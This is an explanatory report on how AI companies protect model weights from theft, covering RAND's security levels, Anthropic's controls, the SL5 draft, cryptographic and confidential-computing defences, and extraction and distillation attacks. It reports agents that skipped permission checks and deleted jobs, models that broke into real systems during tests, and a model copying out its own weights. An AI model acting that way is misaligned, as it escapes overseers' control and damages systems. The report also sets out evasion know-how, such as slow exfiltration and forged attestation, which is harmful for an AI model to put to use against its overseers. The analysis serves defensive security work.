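Neither LLaMA nor Miqu was a model of this kind. Meta had already described LLaMA publicly and was giving it to outsiders, and Mistral was about to replace Miqu with something better. Both companies could therefore treat their leaks as minor, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if someone with permission to handle a leading company's unreleased model took a copy home.

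## How AI companies protect stored model weights

To steal an unreleased model, an insider has to reach the weights and then move a very large file without anyone noticing. AI companies try to block both steps, and they and their critics often judge these protections on a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about the third level, which should stop criminals but not the hackers of a major power.

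### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary, such as cracking passwords or bribing employees. Others include getting a spy hired, picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off, and staging an armed break-in. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

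The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. With the experts' help, they scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against a technology company with only basic security. Each class has a matching security level, and a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. If a method scored 1 for amateurs and 3 for criminal gangs, a company would have to defend against that method only from the gangs' level upwards.

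SL1 and SL2 are meant to stop amateurs, as well as professionals looking for easy targets. The higher levels are meant to stop attackers who want a specific company's weights.

- **SL3** should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. At this level RAND wants staff to work with the weights through approved programs that resist copying, instead of opening the file itself. The company also has to get rid of stray copies, since a thief who finds a less secure copy can ignore the main defences.
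- **SL4** should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states. These attackers may know of flaws in common software that its makers have not found, called zero-days, so keeping software up to date is not enough. The company needs several layers of defence, so that one unknown flaw does not expose the weights.
- **SL5** should have a reasonable chance against the operations to which those states give top priority, which might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

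Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably too difficult for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so SL4 and SL5 require some defences that SL3 does not.

The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low, because several national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. It also warns against judging a defence by the cost of breaking it once, because a state that has already paid for a hacking tool can reuse it for much less.

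The scores also describe a single attempt, but a company with a valuable model should expect more than one. An operation with a 10% chance of success has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Approval by two people

Insiders are hard to stop because the company has already given them some access. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and companies mainly respond by preventing anyone from acting alone. In an early post on security, Anthropic described a system in which nobody has permanent access to the most important machines. Employees who need access ask a colleague, give a reason and receive access for a limited time.

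How much this helps depends on how many people can take part. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would help a thief | Chance that at least two would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk to about a twentieth in a group of ten. In a group of 1,000 it makes almost no difference, because the thief will nearly always have two possible accomplices. A company therefore has to reduce the number of people with access before the rule can help much. Linwei Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the documents he took. No approval rule would have protected documents shared that widely.

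The table assumes that two dishonest employees can find each other and approve each other's requests. A company can make this harder by assigning the approver, since a dishonest employee's request may then go to an honest colleague. However, a hacker with two people's stolen logins is as dangerous as two dishonest employees, and busy colleagues may approve requests without reading them.

### A limit on outgoing traffic

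Weights have an advantage over fingerprints when a thief tries to send them out over a network. Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That is 8 trillion bits, and the time to move them is

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying the model out at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The table compares this with copying 5.6 million fingerprint templates, one for each person whose prints the OPM intruders took, assuming one kilobyte each.

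| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| The same weights rounded to half a byte | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 5.6 million templates | 45 seconds | 75 minutes |

Compressing the weights by rounding them shortens the times, as the second row shows. Miqu's weights had already been rounded this way when they leaked, and the model still worked well. A thief who accepts a cruder copy could round the weights further.

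A careful thief would use only a small part of the connection, because a sudden rise in traffic would attract attention. At 1% of the connection's speed, copying the weights would take about nine days at the faster speed and two and a half years at the slower one. The second OPM intruder went undetected for 343 days. In that time, at 1% of the slower speed, a thief could copy all the templates many times over but only about a third of the model, or three-quarters of the rounded version. By the time the thief had the rest, free models would probably have caught up with the stolen one.

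In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments where its weights are stored. Such limits are hard to tighten because a company selling access to a model has to send out the model's answers. If a million people were each receiving 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, the answers would require 1.6 gigabits per second. At that rate, a trillion-byte model could be copied out in less than an hour and a half.

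The company could divide those users among 1,000 separate groups of machines and limit each group to its share of the traffic. A thief inside one group would then need 58 days. But each group would hold its own copy of the model, which would create more places to break in. A thief who got into all the groups could also take a different piece from each and finish as quickly as before.

A traffic limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out by hand. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and someone took the border photographs from CBP's test site on an ordinary USB drive. The company therefore has to control the ports on its machines and who has physical access to them, as well as its network.

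### What Anthropic has published

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a security standard it calls ASL-3 to its most capable models. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the scale is Anthropic's own. In its report on the standard, Anthropic says the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers. It counts more than 100 separate controls, many of which other security-conscious companies already used.

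In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of that document, lists ten controls that protect the weights. OPM's second intruder had needed only a contractor's password, and several of these controls make a stolen password less useful. Staff need a physical security key and an approved device, and those with powerful cloud accounts must verify their identity again every hour. Anthropic's systems also refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

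Other controls are meant to protect the weights if an attacker has already got in. Machines run only approved programs, the network has internal barriers, and Anthropic restricts where in the cloud anyone can store data. Two people have to approve access to weights, and a central system monitors for unusual activity. The traffic limit is there in case all the other controls fail.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them from the public version and did not say which six. It has a good reason to withhold the caveats, since they could reveal weaknesses to attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the caveats are minor, so the list is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do than of how well the controls work.

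An incident in the report shows the benefit of giving outsiders limited access to a model instead of a copy. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send questions to a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including one called Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and no weights were exposed. Because the contractors had only a key, Anthropic could end their access by revoking it. It could not have done this if they had held the weights, as Meta's researchers and Mistral's customers did.

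Another incident involved AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI, so the company found out from the damage, whereas an agent copying a file would have caused no visible damage.

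Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still did not cover all staff or all use of sensitive computers. The company examined only 0.2% of some kinds of internal AI traffic. If an agent spread its misconduct over 100 exchanges of that kind, random sampling would have about an 18% chance of catching at least one.

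Security settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. No weights left Anthropic, but a limit on outgoing traffic depends on the same kind of setting.

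eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, so staff have to allow each connection deliberately. Anthropic has also reduced the number of people with standing access to systems that hold weights. This reduction is an improvement, but it suggests that some staff had kept the permanent access that Anthropic's early post advised companies to abolish.

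### Which attackers are out of scope

Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop every attacker. According to ai.rud.is, the August report covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine several zero-days in a new way. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently protect its weights against the excluded attackers.

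Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and AI is making attackers more capable faster than defenders can adapt. Its efforts to stop misuse, such as checking customers more closely and making distillation harder, may also make stealing the weights a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower promise. An earlier version of its policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that weights in a cloud company's data centre are only as safe as the cloud company makes them. Anthropic's approval rule binds its own employees but can't stop a data centre's owner from opening a machine.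 How serious the objection is depends on whether the attacker is a rogue technician, whom locked racks and staff checks can deal with, or the whole cloud company. To protect weights from the company, Anthropic would need hardware that secures them even from the people who run it, such as confidential computing.

### Just short of the third level

Two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

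An outside review is limited by the reviewers' access to a company's internal systems. Even if these reviewers had none, their main conclusion about Anthropic would be hard to dismiss, because Anthropic, with full access to its own systems, had reached a similar one in August. Access matters more for judging whether the companies are at SL3 or slightly below it.

Anthropic could meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders and Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The size of this gap depends on how skilled a disgruntled employee is, and an engineer who looks after the weights every day is probably highly skilled.

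OpenAI's rating is based mainly on what the two unnamed people and Rosen said, so it is less certain than Anthropic's. But it fits Anthropic's statement that nobody in the industry can yet keep out the most capable states.

Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it has achieved itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the third version of the company's safety policy, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers name RAND's security level 4 (SL4) and cover insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts these recommendations in a separate chapter from the company's own roadmap. This separation is honest, but it also means the recommendations are not a promise about Anthropic's own security.

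The *Financial Times* report followed news that both companies had found ways to break some of the encryption that protects banking and national security. A model that can find such weaknesses is worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than one that can only help with routine writing, so the same protection leaves more at risk than it did in 2024.

### Planning for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for the highest level. The team works with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft.

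The task force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips, because companies can make simpler changes, such as new password rules, within the six months. It groups the measures into ten families from NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

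Everything that can access the protected models is kept in rooms built to the US government's rules for handling highly sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind them. A company has to plan all this before construction, because cutting holes for cables and air ducts afterwards could ruin the shell.

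AI chips should decrypt model weights only internally, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on another processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the next generation is still being designed.

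Staff vetting also takes a long time. The draft divides employees into five tiers, from those who need only basic checks to a small group of custodians. The company interviews the custodians and people who know them. When two people approve an operation on the weights, at least one must be a custodian, and two authorised people must be in the protected rooms at all times. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the job. But a private company cannot investigate people as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting would ever be enough.

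The protected network has no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights are stored in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even a thief who controls all of an enclave's software can't raise the speed. If a company needs to move more data than the limit allows, couriers carry it on drives, which must be encrypted because they could be lost, as the scanners in Afghanistan were.

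Two encryption devices from different manufacturers guard each connection between protected buildings, so that a fault in one does not expose the traffic. The second device may not help if both use the same algorithm and somebody breaks it, which seems less far-fetched after the discoveries of December 2026.

A network without an internet connection cannot serve the public, and RAND assumed in its 2024 framework that companies needed their models online. Thiergart and colleagues, however, expect that once models can do AI research by themselves, companies will value them mainly for internal research. An SL5 network would therefore suit an unreleased model, which is also the kind whose theft could do the most harm. Before selling the model, the company would have to move it to a less protected network, where a thief could then steal it.

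The draft treats a model that tries to copy out its own weights as a kind of insider. Many of the defences against human insiders also apply to such a model. A traffic limit, for example, works equally well against a person and a program. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to a later version.

### What SL5 would cost researchers

The SL5 draft requires every program to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs inside a weight enclave. This rules out the usual practice of writing a few lines of code, running them and revising them based on the result. Researchers could still experiment freely on the wider protected network, but without direct access to the weights. The rule would slow down people who study the inner workings of models more than most, because they need that access.

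The traffic limit would be a bigger problem for companies that train one model across several sites, because it prevents the sites from exchanging the huge amounts of data they need to share throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending drives between sites once a day, but admit that this kind of training may be impossible under their rules.

Knowledge of how to build a model is even harder to protect than the model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied RAND's method to the techniques and design ideas that improve AI systems. They found 44 ways to steal them, slightly more than for weights. A company can keep weights in one guarded place, but research ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, which it can't isolate together. Someone can give away an important idea in a short conversation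 or by leaving it on a screen visible to a visitor.

Limiting outgoing traffic does not protect short documents, since a ten-kilobyte page of notes takes less than a hundredth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second. Ding needed only a note-taking app to copy Google's documents, and engineers who change jobs take a good deal of knowledge with them without copying anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge of each method so that few people know all of it and a single leak reveals only part. They propose five levels of protection, similar to those for weights. The first two mostly extend what well-run companies already do, and the third adds formal secrecy classes and internal network barriers. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers often make progress by hearing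 about each other's failures, so dividing knowledge too finely may prevent some of the discoveries a company wants to protect.

Guarding only the weights still has some value, because a thief who steals just the ideas has to pay for the computing power and data to train a new model, which may take many months. But if the thief is a rival state with plenty of both, SL5 protection for the weights would gain much less time than it appears to.

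### Can a company keep weights from a major power?

The SL5 Task Force thinks Security Level 5 (SL5) can be reached in time if the work starts now. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it calls for companies, chip makers and governments to work together, and predicts that otherwise AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The timetable is tight even if the effort goes well. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, the earlier of the two years in which the task force hopes SL5 will be available.

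Former officials also want the government more involved. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Mehta reports. Rosen wants the government to give the companies expert help and secret information about threats. A government can vet staff and share intelligence in ways no company can, but a company that accepts this help has to trust the government with more access. RAND points out that companies have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home.

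Sceptics can point to the severe breaches RAND lists at American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. The intelligence agencies had vetted staff and guarded buildings but still could not keep their own hacking tools secret, so a software company with thousands of engineers seems unlikely to do better. Encrypting the stored file also would not stop a state that can read the weights while the model runs.

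These failures do not prove that weights can't be protected, because the stolen hacking tools and documents were small. Weights are so large that a hardware limit on connection speed can make copying them out take years, a protection that most secrets can't have. The limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so confidence in SL5 depends heavily on guards, building design and honest custodians. States have centuries of experience in finding weaknesses in these areas.

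The argument is also less absolute because models soon become outdated. Suppose that better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. Over a model's two most valuable years, the risk falls from 36% to about 10%. A state may still steal the model eventually, but by then other developers would often have better ones.

It is harder to say whether the improvement justifies slower research. For example, if strict security slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. If it had a six-month lead over its rivals and a theft would erase that lead, security would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points to save more time than it took, because 20% of six months is 1.2 months. The cut from 20% to 5% is only 15 points, so it would not be enough.

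That calculation includes only the company's lead, not the harm that criminals or a hostile state might do to other people with the stolen model, which the company has less reason to consider. A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful competitor. Both are reasons for Neuberger's proposal to make stronger security compulsory, although a rule that applies only to American companies would still let foreign rivals gain ground.

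## Protecting a model while it is in use

A company can encrypt the stored copy of a model so that a thief who takes the file without the key gets nothing useful. Template protection gives biometric custodians something similar. But a processor normally needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the company has to decrypt them on every machine that runs it, where an intruder can look for them. Cryptographic methods can calculate with hidden weights, but they are still far too slow for large models. Special hardware can decrypt the weights while hiding them from the machine's owner, with little loss of speed, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken this protection several times. Customers can also learn about a model from its answers, whichever method protects the weights.

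### Calculating with encrypted numbers

A language model mostly multiplies and adds, so it can run under homomorphic encryption, which can match encrypted faces in a fraction of a second. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a Meta model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. Processing 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older method on the same chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

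Those times cover a single pass through the model, which produces the first token of an answer. Without encryption, the pass requires about a trillion multiplications, which an H100 at full speed can do in a few milliseconds.

Fan and colleagues' system protects the customer's question but leaves the weights unencrypted on the server, where an intruder could copy them as easily as from any other server. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) explains that homomorphic schemes can encrypt the weights instead, which would suit a developer that must run its model on someone else's machines.

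A model is likely to run more slowly when its weights are encrypted than when only the question is. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an especially large amount of computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). When only the question is encrypted, most multiplications pair an encrypted number with an ordinary one. When the weights are encrypted, the first layer produces encrypted results, so every later layer has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted weights.

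The key that decrypts the model's answers would also decrypt its weights, so the developer would have to keep that key off the machine running the model and take part in decrypting every answer.

### Why a short code is easier than a model

World's system multiplies 12,800 pairs of numbers to compare two iris codes. A model with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion multiplications for each token, roughly 625,000 times as many.

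Those multiplications can't all run at once on separate machines, because each layer of a model needs the results of the layer before, and Fan and colleagues' model has 32 layers. Every homomorphic multiplication also uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation. When that capacity runs out, the machine has to refresh the number before continuing. One refresh took about 19 milliseconds on an H100 in You and colleagues' tests. An iris comparison multiplies each pair only once, so it can finish without a refresh.

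Models also use functions that homomorphic encryption can't calculate directly, such as exponentials. The software replaces them with sums of powers, which work well only over a limited range. For example, the exponential of x is close to

1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

when x is small. At x = 1 the formula gives 2.67, and the true value is 2.72. At x = 5 it gives 39, and the true value is 148. A wider range needs more terms, and therefore more multiplications and refreshes. Fan and colleagues adjust the model beforehand to keep unusually large values under control.

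### Splitting the weights among several parties

Multi-party computation lets several parties run a model together when each holds only a secret share of the weights, much as World's holders compare iris codes. The parties can add numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, and functions such as exponentials take several rounds of messages. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 20 rounds, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between two countries and back. The parties would spend 80 seconds per token waiting for messages. Putting the machines in one building would remove most of the delay but, as with the iris codes, would undo much of the benefit of splitting the weights.

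*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use these methods. The largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. One system handled 70 billion weights but encrypted only part of the calculation. The paper also estimates what a model with 70 billion weights would cost.

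| Method | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No encryption | Tens of milliseconds | None |
| Two parties, using keys that a third prepares in advance | About 2 minutes | 58 GB |
| Three parties | 27 minutes | 21 GB |
| Two parties, combined with homomorphic encryption | 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, 32 questions at once | 7.6 minutes | Not estimated |
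| Homomorphic encryption alone, one question | 4 hours | Not estimated |

The two-minute figure excludes preparation time. The third party first has to supply about 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query, which takes around 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. Even without this step, a 200-token answer would take more than six hours.

The table is better for judging the scale of the problem than for choosing a method. Das and colleagues could directly compare the published results of only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, because researchers use different hardware, protect different things and leave out different overheads. Most of the systems also assume that every party follows the agreed procedure, but a thief who has taken over one party might not.

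Progress on small models has been fast. In December 2025, *CryptoTensors* (2025) cited several minutes for an encrypted pass through a model with about 100 million weights. On one chip, You and colleagues now need 15 seconds for a model of similar size. But homomorphic encryption is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary calculation, according to another review that Das and colleagues cite. If the number of chips needed rose by the same factor, a company that serves its customers with 1,000 chips would need ten million.

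### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing avoids most of this cost because the processor works on ordinary, decrypted numbers. It relies on hardware to stop anybody else from reading them. A company that wants to run its model on a rented machine would use it like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The rented machine loads the program that will run the model. The processor encrypts that program's memory with a key that the machine's owner never receives.
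3. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs a report containing it. The AI chip signs a report about itself too. The chipmakers certify the signing keys, so a stranger's computer cannot pose as a genuine chip.
4. The company's server checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If they match, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the approved program can read.
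5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The hardware encrypts data again whenever it travels between chips.

If a dishonest technician adds one line of code to make the program save the weights to a disk, the hash changes and the company's server refuses to send the key. But the check does not show that the approved program is safe. If the company approves a program with a flaw that lets outsiders read its memory, the hardware will still certify it.

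*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much the protection slows Nvidia's B200 chips by running the same models on the same machine with it on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights produced about 1.5% fewer tokens per second on four chips and about 3% fewer on eight. The slowdown was larger for training, at 10% to 13%, because the chips exchange more data.

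Badly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. The protection adds at least 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the chip, and producing one token can take many instructions. In a test with 181 instructions per step, sending them one by one made each step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling them cut that to 1.04 times.

Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not security, and their company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in reporting a small slowdown. But *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier tests that also found a slowdown of less than 7%. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of speed, though a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025),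 which lists the theft of intellectual property among the main threats to language models, concludes that this kind of hardware is the only practical way to protect a model in use.

Cloud companies already sell confidential machines to customers who want to keep their data private. It is harder to find out which AI companies use them to protect their most valuable weights. The SL5 draft lists chips that decrypt weights internally among the things to prepare, which suggests that the industry does not yet have all it needs. Anyone can download most of the models that Asad and Grunseid ran, so those weights were not secret.

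The technology could also help a developer that lets customers run its model themselves. *CryptoTensors* proposes a file format that keeps weights encrypted during distribution. Combined with confidential computing, such a file could have let Mistral's early customers run Miqu without holding an unencrypted copy that could be leaked. But the machines would have been in the customers' own buildings, where the hardware's protection is weakest.

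### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on confidential computing. In each, the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with the type in current servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail is cheap and simple and takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

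The most serious result for AI companies is that an attacker can forge the signed report. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on Intel's systems the key that signs the reports is in memory, where the attack can expose it. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also undermines the reports from Nvidia's AI chips, because the chips depend on the processor beside them. If an AI company's server accepts a forged report, it will send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine. Unless the company also checks where its machines are, a thief may be able to do this with one genuine machine in their own office, without breaking into the company's data centre.

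The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

The reply is consistent with the companies' earlier statements, but it leaves a gap in the protection customers are buying. They pay for confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, yet its staff can open the machines. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists several groups who could mount such an attack, including technicians, contractors, anyone who tampers with a machine during delivery, and governments that compel access.

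DDRop, the researchers' own attack, was disclosed in September 2026. It uses about $159 worth of parts and works because the processor can tell whether its memory is encrypted but not whether the contents are current. An attacker who controls the server's software and has had brief access to the machine can make it accept old data as current. On Intel's systems, the researchers used this to forge a report. They could also read another customer's memory, but The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed this only in Intel's default mode. A stronger optional mode should make reading that memory harder, but it does not prevent the forgery.

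Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's confidential machines that lets whoever controls the host computer read a protected program's memory or forge its reports.

Manufacturers repair some of these weaknesses. In August 2026 Intel released firmware updates for several flaws in its confidential machines, the most serious of which it rated high severity (Intel, 2026). AMD has introduced measures against some aspects of the memory attacks, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). But the main cause of the 2025 attacks is in the hardware. The processor always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so an attacker can learn from repetition. Sakurai notes that an older Intel design avoided this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. He therefore thinks waiting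 for a hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

Companies can check who holds a machine before they send it a key. Intel has a scheme in which the owner signs a certificate for each processor, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Sakurai's version works with several manufacturers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to each check. These certificates would stop a thief from using a machine in an office, but they don't protect against a dishonest technician inside an approved data centre. They also require companies to trust the data centre's owner again.

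Confidential computing is still worth having for weights, because a hacker who takes over the host computer may otherwise be able to read them from memory. With confidential computing and up-to-date firmware, the hacker would probably also need somebody to open the machine. The guarded rooms in the SL5 draft would make that much harder, so the two protections work better together.

### Recovering one layer through the public interface

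None of this hides a model's answers, which can contain exact information about its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with less than $20 of ordinary queries (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token it might produce next. There are far more scores than internal numbers, so some scores can be calculated from others. For example, a model with two internal numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens might give those tokens the scores a, b and a + b. One question produces the scores 2, 1 and 3, another 4, 0 and 4, and a third 1, 5 and 6. The third score is always the sum of the other two. An attacker who notices this knows how the three tokens' scores are related and that the model uses only two internal numbers.

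The attacker can't recover the layer's weights exactly, because halving every internal number and doubling every weight in the layer would give the same scores. The layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered could therefore differ from the original by changes of this kind, but they also learned exactly how many internal numbers each model used, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They found this count for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

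They did not obtain the earlier layers, so they could not run the models. In a model with 70 billion weights, 8,192 internal numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last layer has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. The earlier layers are much harder to reach because their results pass through many calculations before an outsider sees them. By contrast, yes-or-no answers from a face recognition system can reveal a whole template, which may have only 512 numbers.

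The attack relied on features that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder after the researchers warned them. This required no retraining, because the leak came from how much detail the interfaces gave.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can be done with answers alone. A developer can withhold probabilities from its customers but still has to give them the answers they pay for. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help either, because the data leaves in ordinary responses to customers.

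In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling AI models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies had taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round regional restrictions by buying access through resellers, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

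NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. The agencies also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", but they object to companies breaking the developers' terms of use and disguising who they are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms place restrictions on using their models to build competing ones, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal.

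The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The agencies call it "the critical core" of the six companies' AI development, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation partly from the scale of the campaigns, which is weak evidence by itself. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small amount of good data can still make a large difference late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code, so the low share does not show that distillation was unimportant.

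Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 was already public by then, but later versions of V3 could have used the two models, so the error may be only in the dates.

Developers can make distillation more expensive. The agencies advise them to look for unusual patterns of use, share information about suspicious accounts, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million customers, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the customers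 receiving worse answers would be honest.

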